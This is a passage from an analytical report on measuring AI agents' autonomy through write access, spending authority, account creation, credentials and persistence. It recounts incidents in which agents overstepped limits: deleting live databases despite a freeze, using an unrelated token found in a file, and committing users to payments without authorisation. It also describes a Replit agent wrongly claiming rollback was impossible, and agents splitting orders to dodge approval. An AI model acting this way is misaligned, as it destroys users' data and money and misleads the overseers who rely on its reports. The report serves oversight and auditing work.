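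`save_draft` can accurately be labeled "drafting" whatever the model produces, as long as the code is correct and the agent has no other way to reach the folder. The `write_file` version shows why splitting the shell into separate tools is not enough. Rapid7, a security company that examined working MCP servers, considers loosely defined parameters such as unbounded file paths far more dangerous than clever prompts. It also found that arbitrary code execution was the least common capability among those servers, though its summary gives no counts. That is mildly reassuring about MCP, but a coding agent's command line is usually part of its harness, so a survey of MCP servers would miss it.

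Some agents need the command line. A coding agent has to run whatever tests and build programs a project uses, and nobody can write a separate tool for each in advance. The operator can still limit what the commands reach, for instance by running them in a sandbox that holds a disposable copy of the code and no credentials. The grade for write access then depends on what the sandbox allows. The agent can change anything in the copy, but nothing outside it changes until someone merges the agent's work.

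### What can be measured

The simplest measure is the number of objects the agent can write to, such as tables, folders, mailboxes and storage volumes. In the ordering deployment, the stock database adds one table to the count. AWS automatically produces a similar measure by marking each access level in a policy as "Full" or "Limited", but "Limited" can mean one action or all but one. A count is also incomplete without a description of what each object holds, since a single storage volume may contain all of a company's data.

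An analyst has to assess reversibility separately for each kind of write, asking whether anyone can undo it, for how long, and whether the agent's own credential can destroy the means of undoing it. Nobody can recall an order email once the supplier has acted on it. A deleted stock record can be restored if the database keeps backups that the agent's credential cannot delete.

The office can measure time to restore by restoring a backup and timing it. It also needs to know the backup's age, because an office that recovers in ten minutes from a three-month-old copy has still lost three months of orders.

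An analyst can calculate the share of writes that need approval from the settings and the logs, but the figure is easy to misread. Suppose the office lets the ordering agent record deliveries without approval but requires the buyer's approval to remove discontinued products, and in one week the agent records 198 deliveries and removes two products. Only 1% of its writes needed approval, yet a person approved every deletion. If deliveries needed approval and deletions did not, the share would be 99% and the deletions would go through unchecked. The share is therefore useful only when the analyst calculates it separately for each grade. It also omits any write that bypasses the harness.

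### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application there when the agent deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent had direct access to the database so that it could build and test the application. But at the time Replit used one database for both testing and the live application, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and SaaStr says the platform had no way to enforce one.

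The deletion was reversible. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. Fortune also reported the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results, but the model generated this explanation when Lemkin questioned it, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

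A record of the agent's write permission would have shown the danger if it had identified the actual database and everything that used it. The entry "Can write to the development database" would have been true but misleading. "Can delete any table in the database behind the live application" would probably have stopped Lemkin. That entry would also have been the same before and during the freeze, so he could have seen that the freeze had not reduced the agent's access.

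Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode provides an enforceable freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it searched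 for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The API call took nine seconds and also deleted the volume's backups.

Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Abdelwahab, disputes part of this. It says that this token covered the whole account, but that narrower ones existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides have an interest, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product, but their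 accounts are mostly compatible. The narrower tokens limit where a token works, but apart from a separate system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit which operations it can perform. A token for managing the live system's domains could therefore probably still have deleted the live volume.

The agent's declared permissions would not have revealed any of this. A careful record would have listed write access to staging and a command line, and separately a domain token. To discover the danger, an auditor would have had to search the files the agent could read, find the token, and check with Railway what the token allowed. Crane's project rules also prohibited destructive commands. He concludes that such prompts are advisory and that the systems the agent calls should enforce the limits.

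A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, says that the dashboard also required the user to be an administrator and to pass two-factor authentication if it was set up. The post includes code that deletes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay. A record listing deletions on Railway as reversible would therefore have been wrong for the agent, which used the programming interface.

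PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed Railway later recovered it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so if the delay had applied in April, he would have had nearly two days to undo it.

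## Authority to spend money

Undoing a payment requires someone else to return the money. The payment method mostly determines how much an agent can spend, whether the office can recover the money and how quickly anyone can cut the agent off.

An agent can also spend without holding any means of payment. The record for the ordering deployment lists no money, since suppliers invoice the office, but each order the agent sends creates a debt. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes an agent made by the startup Instinct that booked a dinner for its user, Annica Benning, on a night when she had other plans. She then had to have the agent ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian news report, repeats a case from the New York Times in which an American entrepreneur asked an agent to get him a speaking slot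 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs without his authorisation. A record of spending authority should therefore cover anything that can make someone owe money, as well as cards and accounts.

### Ways to pay

| Means of payment | Who can set a limit | Who can reverse a payment | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The bank, and the cardholder if the bank offers the setting | The merchant by refunding, or the bank after a dispute | The cardholder, by freezing or replacing the card |
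| Payment token with limits | The customer, with the issuer enforcing it | As for a card | The issuer, which can leave the card itself working |
| Signed mandate | The user, when signing | Depends on the card or account behind it | The user can cancel that card; otherwise the mandate lapses at its expiry time |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever writes the wallet's rules, if it has any; otherwise the balance is the limit | The recipient, by sending the money back | Anyone else who holds the key, by moving the balance |
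| Metered service | The account holder, if the provider offers a cap that stops the service | The provider, by waiving the bill | The account holder, by deleting the agent's key |

An agent can pay with the user's card by typing in the number or using one that a shop or browser has saved. The bank may have no sign that anyone but the cardholder is buying. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking firm Nametag, says banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by agents they authorised. He suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits its spending whatever it does.

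Some customers instead give an agent their bank login, which exposes the whole account. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* relays an Axios report that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are taking steps against agents in customers' accounts, though the reporting does not establish any financial losses. Wells Fargo and Citi now hold customers responsible for the mistakes of agents they let use their accounts, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

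An approval step for card payments may not cover other balances, such as store credit. Benning's agent normally sends her a link to approve before it charges a card. After she returned a swimsuit and asked it for alternatives, it bought a bikini with her store credit, which she says required no approval. A record that listed "card, with approval" would have been accurate about the card but would have omitted the agent's ability to spend store credit.

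A payment token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. American Express published a scheme of this kind, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the system records the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer authenticates and approves them. The system then issues a token representing those instructions. The agent's software exchanges this token for a payment credential, which it uses at checkout in place of the real card number. The approved instructions set the scope of that credential, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. The scheme had no live integrations when it launched.

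American Express also promises to cover charges caused by an agent's error. Kiplinger lists this protection as already available, but the company's wording, as quoted by ABC Money, begins "in the future". Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. If an agent holds the key, no bank can force a refund of its payments. The owner can revoke the agent's access only by moving the balance elsewhere before the agent spends it, and needs a copy of the key to do so. Many of the payment tools now offered to agents work this way. Stein counted over 1,200 MCP servers able to make payments by January 2026 and found a concentration in cryptocurrency.

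An agent with a key to a metered service can spend money by calling it, though few people would list the key as a means of payment. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an agent that a global financial-services provider used to fix anomalies in its accounts. When the agent met a corrupted value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept retrying. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000, with no attacker involved. Churchill writes for a vendor's blog and is repeating press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, so the details are third-hand. On these figures the average call cost at most $3.33, and a limit of $200 per payment would not have blocked any of the calls.

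The distinction between metered use and ordinary purchases is also becoming less clear. In March 2026, Visa announced support for card payments that agents make from the command line, including payments for API calls, cloud resources and computing power (Visa, 2026).

### What the parties sign in Google's protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a published scheme for signed mandates. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, adding support for purchases made while the user is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards. PYMNTS reported that one of the alliance's working groups is developing it alongside Verifiable Intent, a similar scheme from Mastercard.

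AP2 records what the user allows in digitally signed records called mandates. A person or program signs a mandate with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. Each is "open" while it states only conditions, and "closed" once it names a particular transaction.

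AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent could buy something, such as office toner, when nobody will be there to approve the purchase.

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates, for instance one toner cartridge, for no more than $200, from one named merchant, within the next hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the drafts to the buyer. The buyer authenticates, and the surface signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
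3. The buyer leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the cart with its prices.
4. The agent signs closed mandates with its own private key. They contain a hash of the merchant's cart, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the cart changes.
5. The credential provider, which holds the payment details, checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and issues a payment token.
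6. The merchant checks the closed checkout mandate against its own cart and the buyer's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart. Both return signed receipts.

The sample data in AP2's *Payment Mandate* follows this pattern. The user authorizes the agent to pay one merchant up to $200 within an hour, and 13 seconds later the agent closes a mandate for $199.

The merchant can therefore verify that the agent holds a key somebody authorised, that the agent approved exactly the cart the merchant priced, and that the cart meets the conditions in the checkout mandate. The spending conditions go to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. Any party that receives a condition it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed. An unsure merchant can also require the user to come back and confirm. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*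 gives the example of a request that doesn't specify an exact product.

How much the first signature proves depends on who made it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, the user has a credential from an outside issuer, and the merchant trusts that issuer to guarantee that the user saw and approved the mandate. In the other, the agent's provider asks the user and then signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that the provider did ask and that it kept the key away from the agent.

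The signatures don't show that the mandate matches what the buyer wanted. The agent drafts the mandate, and if the draft specifies the wrong cartridge and the buyer approves it without reading closely, every later check passes. The signed records can show what each party saw, but the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls the protocol "no help" when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. The specification leaves dispute resolution to others.

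PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an extension that connects AP2 to x402, a cryptocurrency payment standard, so that agents can pay directly from a wallet. Checks before payment matter more for wallet payments because the user has no bank to complain to afterwards.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants check that an agent is legitimate. Visa vets each agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that Visa has approved the agent and that nobody has altered the request. It doesn't show how much the user was willing to spend, so an auditor should not record a verified agent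 as having a spending limit.

### Limits and their arithmetic

An auditor can ask for six quantities: the limit per payment, the limit per period, the number of payments, the permitted payees, how much of the spending is reversible, and the time it takes to revoke the agent's authority. Any of them is easy to misread alone. With a limit of p per payment and n payments a day, the most an agent can spend in d days is

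maximum = p × n × d

An AI system limited to $200 per payment and 20 payments a day can spend at most 200 × 20 × 30 = $120,000 in 30 days. If it also has a total budget, the maximum is the smaller of that budget and $120,000.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|
| $200 a payment | No maximum |
| $200 a payment, 20 payments a day | $120,000 |
| The same, to ten payees with a separate budget of $1,000 each | $10,000 |
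| The same, with one budget of $1,000 for all ten payees | $1,000 |

Separate budgets for each payee also let the total grow without anyone changing an amount. If each budget is $1,000, adding an eleventh payee raises the total from $10,000 to $11,000. According to its developer documentation, the payments company Dakota addresses this by letting customers add a payee only if the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

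The ordering deployment can send orders under £200 to ten suppliers every weekday morning without approval, and its record lists no limit on the number of orders. One order per supplier per morning could total just under £44,000 over 22 working days. The deployment could also split a £900 order into five of £180, and the buyer would never see an approval request. An agent might do this without bad intent, to finish the task, if it has learned that large orders get delayed. A weekly total for each supplier would catch this, while a lower threshold would only make the split orders smaller.

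AP2's payment mandate has fields for nearly all of these limits: a range for each payment, a total budget, a frequency from "on demand" to annual, a maximum number of payments, a list of payees and a range of dates. Most of these fields are optional. An auditor should also check the units, because a program that confuses cents with dollars will be wrong by a factor of 100. The documentation defines the maximum per payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and the entry for budgets names a currency without specifying whether the amount is in cents or dollars.

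Budgets are harder to enforce than limits on single payments. A credential provider can check a $200 cap from one mandate, but a budget requires a running total of what the agent has already spent. If two providers each kept their own total for a $1,000 budget, the agent could spend $2,000. Partly for this reason, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework. EMVCo says cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared record that participants can consult. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate for a second checkout unless the first was rejected, but the parties that release the money also need to track spending, because that rule binds only the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker.

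Time to revocation matters because loss builds up until someone stops the agent:

loss before cut-off = rate of spending × time to revoke

where the time includes noticing the problem. The accounting agent in Churchill's example spent at least $833 a minute on average. Somebody who took 15 minutes to notice and delete its key would have lost about $12,500, while a cap of $500 that halted the service would have stopped the agent within about 36 seconds. An alert at $500 would only have started the 15 minutes.

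AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A one-hour expiry limits time to revocation to an hour, even if nobody notices a problem. The core specification describes no way to withdraw a mandate early. It allows extra fields from the underlying credential format, including one for looking up a credential's current status, but a mandate need not include that field. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, lists the lack of revocation as a weakness. BIAN is promoting its own protocol and uses names from an older version of AP2, but the criticism still seems fair for long-lasting mandates. An office can measure time to revocation by having a test agent attempt a £1 payment every few seconds, withdrawing the agent's authority, and recording when the payments stop.

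Reversibility is the least certain of the six. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections after an agent's mistake "murky". A cautious auditor would count a payment as reversible only if the merchant's or bank's written terms cover purchases by agents, and would state the deadline for making a claim.

### Money as evidence of autonomy

Money is a good indicator of autonomy because an agent can exchange it for other affordances. Permission to read one mailbox gives access only to that mailbox, but an agent with £500 on a card can choose to buy server time, a web domain, a subscription to a data service or a few hours of a freelancer's work. In terms of the office's access matrix, a card adds the rule that if X can pay and can connect to the internet, then X can rent a computer. A record of the agent's tools would not show a server, even though the agent could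 get one with a single purchase.

Income changes the picture further. An agent with a fixed £500 stops when it has spent the money, but an agent that can also sell its services can refill the account. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, argues that unrestricted access to payment systems is far more consequential when an agent can also earn revenue and buy computing power at scale. The spending limit should therefore appear in a record next to what the agent can earn and whether it may keep it. (Some proposed laws would stop AI systems from owning property at all.)

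The total spent is a poor measure of autonomy by itself. A payroll program at a firm with 200 staff on £2,500 a month pays out £500,000 a month, but people have fixed the payees, amounts and dates. An agent that decides how to spend £50 has more autonomy. One correction is to count only spending where the model chooses the payee, the amount or the timing, and to record which of these it chooses. The ordering deployment chooses the amount and the timing but picks the payee from a list of ten.

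A spending limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did it with one API call and no purchase. In Mint's other case, startup founder Shane Mac gave an agent called "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts, the setting Painter recommends. The agent couldn't move money, but it confused two chat groups with similar names and posted a picture of his account balances and construction costs to his company's Slack.

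## Creating accounts and holding credentials

A mailbox, a bank connection and a card each belong to an account in somebody's name. That name determines whose rights the agent uses, who appears in the logs and who can revoke the agent's access. The purchasing agent could act under the buyer's identity, one that an administrator created for it, or one that it registered itself.

### Borrowed, assigned and self-made identities

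An agent that uses a person's login can do everything that person can do on the site, and the site's log records the agent's actions as the user's. If the user types the password into the chat, the agent can also leak it or reuse it later. *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* (Hale, 2026) covers a product that logs the agent in without showing it the password. According to The Geek's *1Password открыл ИИ-агентам доступ к аккаунтам без передачи паролей*, a Russian report on the same launch, each permission covers a single session and only the entries the user approved beforehand. The agent still has all of the user's access to those accounts during the session.

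An administrator can instead create a service identity, which is an account for the agent with its own credential. The logs then separate the agent's actions from the buyer's, and the administrator can revoke the agent's access without locking her out. But the log may no longer show who requested an action. Biometric Update points out that when an assistant works through a shared admin account, an investigator can find the service account in the log but not the employee who made the request.

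An agent with a browser may also be able to register its own accounts, and these matter most for measurement. Existing logins and service identities are in systems the office already runs or pays for, so an auditor can ask for a list, but a new account at a hosting company appears only in that company's records. Whoever opens an account usually controls all of it, so the agent gets administrator rights over an account created after the auditor's inventory.

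In the access matrix, opening an account is a command that creates an object and makes its creator the owner. Harrison and colleagues' decidable class of systems excludes commands of this kind. The calculation for the nightly job was guaranteed to finish because the matrix had a fixed number of cells, but account creation keeps adding columns. An analyst can get an upper bound on the agent's access by treating all future accounts as one column that covers anything the agent could sign up for. That bound is very loose unless the services check who is signing up.

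### What stands at the sign-up gate

| Check at sign-up | What it establishes | What an agent needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Someone can read mail at this address | Read access to a mailbox |
| Code sent by text message | Someone can read texts to this number | A number whose messages it can read |
| Human test, such as a picture puzzle | The visitor can do something that programs used to find hard | A model that can do it, or a person willing to help |
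| Payment details | Someone can be charged | A stored card or a payment token |
| Identity document with a live face check | A particular person is present | That person's cooperation |

Only the identity check requires a specific person. The email check is the weakest for an office agent, because reading mail is often the first permission it receives. If the drafting deployment also had a browser, it could confirm new accounts in the office's name. Password-reset links arrive in the same mailbox, so it could also take over existing accounts whose passwords can be reset with only a link.

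Some companies now deliberately remove these checks for agents. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and programs, announced on 30 April that agents could open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive an API token for deploying code. A person must still accept the terms of service. PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026) explains that the scheme, designed with the payments company Stripe, works for developers who are already signed in to Stripe. Cloudflare therefore relies on Stripe's existing relationship with the developer instead of running a new set of checks. Search Engine Journal reports that the agent's spending is capped at $100 a month by default.

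Seven weeks later Cloudflare began letting agents deploy programs to temporary accounts that need no account holder. Its *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) describes how an agent can skip signing up, logging in through a browser, clicking through the dashboard and creating a token. The agent adds `--temporary` to the deployment command, and the program runs on the public internet. The account and its contents expire after 60 minutes unless a person claims them, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026). In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Willison (2026) describes having a coding agent build and deploy a small test application this way, which worked as advertised. He also notes that the feature is just as useful to people without agents.

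Counting only the accounts open at one moment is misleading when accounts are temporary. If an agent opens one every hour for a day and nobody claims any of them, an auditor who checks at any moment will find one account, although the agent opens 24 over the day. The agent could also keep its program online all day this way, unless Cloudflare limits repeated use. The useful measure is therefore the number of accounts opened over a period, along with the number currently open.

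Amazon Web Services (AWS) still has a person sign up for an account but has automated the setup that follows. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes a sign-up that accepts a Google, GitHub or Apple login and usually needs no credit card. Micah Walter, an AWS architect, signed in and asked his coding agent for a service that returns a new number on each request. The agent created a function, a database table and a public web address, and access between them was set up automatically, without Walter writing any permission rules. An inventory would list a named human owner for this account, even though no human chose what its parts can access. The rules remain if the customer later moves to the full set of AWS features, so Help Net Security advises reviewers not to assume that a person chose them.

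A sign-up gate can also require computing work for each identity without checking who is behind it. In *Bulletin live*, a small personal project, the message board for agents in Harper requires an agent to solve a 20-bit proof of work before registering a signing key. This takes about a million guesses (2²⁰) on average, which an ordinary computer can do easily. It discourages creating thousands of throwaway identities but not a handful.

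### Acting for a named person

An office that wants to know who was behind an agent's action needs delegated authorisation. The most common basis for it is OAuth, the open standard used when, for example, a user lets an app read a calendar. The user approves the request on the service's own page, and the service gives the app a token with a scope and usually an expiry time. The app never receives the password.

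Biometric Update describes how such a design would handle a request from Emily, a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant to get her view access to a customer's usage dashboard.

1. Emily's sign-in establishes who is asking, and a trusted link matches her to her account in the analytics application.
2. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what Emily may discover. If two match, it asks her which one she means.
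3. A policy check confirms that she works on that customer's account and may request viewing access.
4. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request.
5. The request system checks the submission against that record and accepts it once. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.
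6. A designated approver agrees. A separate service reads the approved details from the workflow, checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, and only then grants access.

Emily consents to the agent asking for access to the dashboard, and the approver consents to Emily seeing it. If the agent tries to grant the access itself, the refused attempt goes into a log that the agent cannot edit.

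Two existing OAuth extensions supply the tokens for such a design. With Token Exchange, the agent presents Emily's token together with its own and receives a new token whose `sub` field identifies Emily and whose `act` field identifies the agent. The application can then tell the agent's calls from hers. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Emily, so an auditor of a firm that uses Token Exchange should check a real token for the `act` field. The other extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces a broad scope such as "read dashboards" with a structured request for one action on one resource.

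An access token's expiry time can understate how long an agent has access. Many services issue a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the access token lasts an hour and the refresh token lasts 90 days, the agent has access for 90 days unless someone revokes it.

These extensions record a delegation, but Emily's employer has to decide what she may delegate, and the receiving application has to enforce that decision. Using OAuth to open accounts is more recent. Cloudflare worked with the login-software company WorkOS on auth.md, a scheme that any service can adopt to let agents register through existing OAuth standards.

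The work at NIST is less advanced. Biometric Update cites NIST's proposed design tenets for managing agent identity, which would separate the software that chooses an agent's actions from the software that authorises them. The Business Times' *AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID*, an opinion column, says NIST is also considering digital passports that others could verify cryptographically. Like a signature under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, such a passport would identify the agent but not show what its user had approved.

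### Whose permission counts

Under OAuth, the service takes part in the delegation because it issues the token, but an agent that operates a browser with its user's login doesn't need the service's cooperation. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant, concerns a case where the user permitted the agent's access but Amazon did not.

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet agent on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

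The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and barred the assistant from the store while the case continued. The law firm Cooley, in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), read the decision to mean that access could be unlawful even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August.

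The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or its Californian counterpart. They also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

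The ruling leaves open whether a user's permission is always enough. It assessed Amazon's chances at an early stage of the case, and the court said that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, might be treated differently. Two shopping agents with the same tools and the same customer login could therefore have different legal positions if one runs on the customer's laptop and the other in the developer's data centre. A permission record should include where the connection starts, which a list of tools normally omits.

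The court also left contract claims open, and Amazon has moved towards them. It lost another attempt to restore the ban on 10 September, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a popup about an unauthorised agent violating conditions its customers had agreed to. The company compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity's spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, defends "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want".

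Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that the judge trimmed Amazon's amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The decision doesn't settle whether Perplexity broke the law.

A measure of autonomy should record the user's permission and the platform's consent separately, since either can change without the other. Muse lost its access to Amazon over a weekend although its users had not withdrawn permission. The record should also distinguish who stores a credential from who can read it. In the same dispute, Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent uses them from secure storage without seeing them, and both statements could be true.

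### What an auditor can count

Suppose an auditor finds four credentials in the open-ended deployment of the purchasing agent.

| Credential | Scope | Age | Created by | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmail session | Everything the buyer can do with mail | 3 days | Buyer | Buyer |
| Stock database key | Edit every record | 410 days | A developer who has left | None |
| Company card | Up to the card's limit | 200 days | Office manager | Office manager |
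| Hosting token | The whole hosting account | 2 days | The agent | None |

The number of credentials is easy to collect but is a poor measure of access without their scope, since one administrator key can give an agent more power than 50 read-only keys. Age helps auditors find credentials made for a forgotten purpose, like the domain token that the agent at PocketOS found. The average age here is about 154 days, which is not close to the age of any of the four credentials, and a rule that flagged only old credentials would miss the hosting token. The auditor should list the scope and age of each credential.

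Two of the four accounts have a named owner (50%). If the auditor had not known about the hosting account, the share would have been two out of three (67%), so overlooking an account without an owner improves the score. The share is meaningful only if the auditor also searches for accounts the agent opened, for instance through confirmation emails, card statements and the harness's log of tool calls. A free temporary account may appear only in the tool-call log. Its provider has better data and could publish how many such accounts people claimed.

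Switching off the agent doesn't close the accounts it opened. If only the agent held the login to the hosting account, the office would have to persuade the hosting company that the account belonged to the office.

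## Running persistently and launching other processes

Switching off the agent may not end its work either. A script it left in the drafts folder will still run that night, and its sub-agents (agents it started and instructed) may carry on. Persistence is a system's ability to keep running or restart, and to keep state such as notes and settings, without a new human instruction. Persistence increases the effect of other permissions because many limits are rates, such as payments per day, so the total an agent can do grows with its running time.

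### The parts of persistence

Persistence has five parts, and a deployment can have any of them without the others. The last column of the table describes the coding agent Claude Code and is based on Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and *Claude Code docs map*.

| Part | Purchasing agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled runs | Starts at eight each weekday | Available, but not running until something sets a schedule |
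| Runs triggered by events | Starts whenever a supplier writes | Available, but not running until something sets a trigger |
| Background work | Compares prices after the buyer goes home | On by default for sub-agents, within one session |
| Memory between sessions | Keeps notes on late deliveries | On by default for the main agent; off for a sub-agent unless its definition turns it on |
| Changing its own settings or instructions | Rewrites its ordering rules | Edited sub-agent definitions take effect within seconds; editing a file needs approval by default |

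The office decides when a scheduled agent runs, but if an event starts the agent, anyone who can cause that event can make it run. If every supplier message starts the purchasing agent, a stranger can start it 500 times by sending 500 emails.

An agent may also be able to schedule its own future runs. Claude Code gives no sub-agent its tool for scheduling a wake-up, but members of the optional "agent teams" keep the tools for creating and deleting scheduled jobs. As with accounts, an auditor should record whether an agent can create schedules as well as which schedules exist at the time of the audit.

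Memory can make a mistake permanent. If a fraudster's email leads the purchasing agent to note that a supplier has a new bank account, every later run starts from that note, even if the buyer has deleted the email. When a Claude Code sub-agent has memory, the harness puts up to 200 lines or 25KB of its notes into the prompt each time it starts. Turning on memory also turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so a sub-agent defined as a read-only reviewer can then write files.

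Turning off the memory feature doesn't guarantee that the agent starts fresh. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, raises the possibility that an agent stores information somewhere on the internet and retrieves it in a later session. Any place the agent can write to and later read from can serve as memory, including the stock database's comments field.

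The ability to change settings deserves the most caution. A Claude Code sub-agent is defined by a text file that lists its tools, its instructions and how it asks for approval, and Claude can write these files. An agent that can edit them without approval can decide what its next sub-agent may do. As a safeguard, a definition in a project's folder can't add its own new MCP server until the user has marked that folder as trusted, but a definition in the user's personal folder can. Write access to either folder belongs in the highest grade of write access, which covers changes to who may do what.

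### What a model adds to an unattended program

Unix computers have run scheduled jobs since the 1970s, and many firms depend on programs that nobody has looked at for years. A typical backup job copies the same database to the same place every night, and its owner can tell what it will do tomorrow by reading the command. If the password has changed, the job fails. The agent at PocketOS had the same problem and looked for another credential. A model-driven process chooses its steps while it runs, partly from text that other people wrote, so running it on the same schedule can lead to actions that nobody foresaw.

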